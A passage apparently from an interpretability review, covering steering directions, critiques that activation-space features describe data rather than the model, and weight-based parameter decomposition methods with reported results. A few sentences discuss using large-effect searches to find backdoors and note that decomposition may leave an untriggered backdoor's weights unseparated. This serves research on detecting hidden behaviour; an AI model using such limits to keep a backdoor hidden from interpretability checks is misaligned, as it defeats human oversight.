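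The result doesn't show how the model normally does arithmetic. Without the vector, it usually got the answer wrong, so whatever the vector engages plays little part in its ordinary answers. Similarly, finding a harmful behaviour this way shows that the model can produce it under that intervention. Finding out whether any real input has the same effect takes further work.

Mack and Turner propose that directions with unusually large effects must be structurally important to the network. Later evidence supports this only in part. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's error-correction tests, directions chosen for a large downstream effect looked more like separate features than the controls did, but less so than concept directions. Liu and Chen's experiments also suggest that a search for large effects may favour hidden pathways, which would make it less suitable for explaining ordinary behaviour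 but more useful for finding backdoors.

### Do directions fitted to activations describe the network?

Natural activations may leave something out, but they may also contain structure that the network ignores. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods that study one layer's activations in isolation tend to find "features of the activations, not features of the model".

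One of their examples is a network that receives two numbers and treats them as independent, although in the data they always fall on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activations, and a researcher may think it is important, but it comes entirely from the data. Even when the network uses a curve, an SAE might divide it into 500 small segments while later layers use 100 different directions.

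In another example, the objects are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers might use colour and shape separately, which takes two active features per object. An SAE with four atoms will instead learn one atom for each kind of object, because then only one has to be active at a time. We can't tell from the activations which description matches the network's computation.

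Their last example concerns neurons that work together to compute a function. A simpler version has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which a later layer adds to get the absolute value of x. The activations are points such as (2, 0) and (0, 3), so an SAE would learn the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the later layer reads along (1, 1), and no input produces an activation in that direction. Requiring directions to resemble activations would therefore exclude (1, 1), the only direction the later layer reads.

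*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives the worry some experimental support. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about its input, so if its SAE features can score as well as a trained model's, a readable feature may reflect patterns in the text that survive any processing. The result shows that the scores are a poor test of what a model has learned, but it doesn't show that features in trained models have no role.

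Several commenters on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post defended activation methods. One replied that interventions can reveal whether the network uses a feature. In the curve example, such an intervention changes one number without the other, which takes the activation off the curve, so this defence relies on off-distribution states. Another commenter thought it would already be very useful to know that a model represents "red" and "square", even if the SAE groups them differently from the model. In the neuron example, the gradient of the output points along the direction that the next layer reads, so a method that includes gradients could find that direction.

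The authors replied that raw neurons also contain all the information in a layer, and that using later computations to find the right description is "the whole job" of a decomposition. They agreed that their examples aren't decisive, and their objection doesn't apply to methods that already use information from several layers.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition responds to the objection by splitting up the network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, approximate each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

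W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads the activation along v_c and writes the result along u_c. A second network learns to predict which pieces are needed at each token, and training keeps the number of needed pieces small. Removing the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. For example, if two pieces contribute 5 and −5 to the output, removing both has no effect but removing only one does, so the method counts both as needed.

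This strict condition makes the method less likely to produce overly specific pieces. Suppose it replaced one general mechanism with many copies, each for a different kind of text. Only one copy would be needed at a time, but leaving the others switched on could make the output far too large. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold. In transcoders, which use a dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input, the number of active features grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size.

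The main decomposition had 9,972 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Keeping only the needed pieces raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training, so the decomposition still misses a good deal. It is also robust only to moderately adversarial removals. When an optimiser spent 20 steps looking for the most damaging combination of unneeded pieces to remove, the output diverged from the original by 0.83. With 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2.

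Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the changes that people are likely to make in practice, rather than perfect robustness. An optimiser can make a good explanation fail by adding up small amounts of interference from mechanisms that are otherwise inactive, much as in the example with 25 features. Moving from activations to weights therefore leaves open how far from ordinary operation an explanation has to hold.

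The method still relies on data to determine which pieces are needed. If no training text contains a backdoor's trigger, the relevant weights remain in the total, but nothing in the method's training favours separating them into a recognisable piece.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that interpreting weights requires activations. A matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into one piece for each number, or into one piece for their sum and one for their difference. Both splits give the same matrix, so Cao et al. use activations to choose between them. Their method jointly learns a sparse dictionary of activations and a set of weight pieces, and each dictionary feature switches on one piece.

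Cao and colleagues tested their method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen3 8B. For Gemma 2 2B, a language model shown five text examples could pick out the one that didn't belong to a piece 62% of the time. With the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it succeeded 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. But Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their pieces are easier to interpret in larger models, but their method has less protection against finding pieces that describe the data instead of the network.
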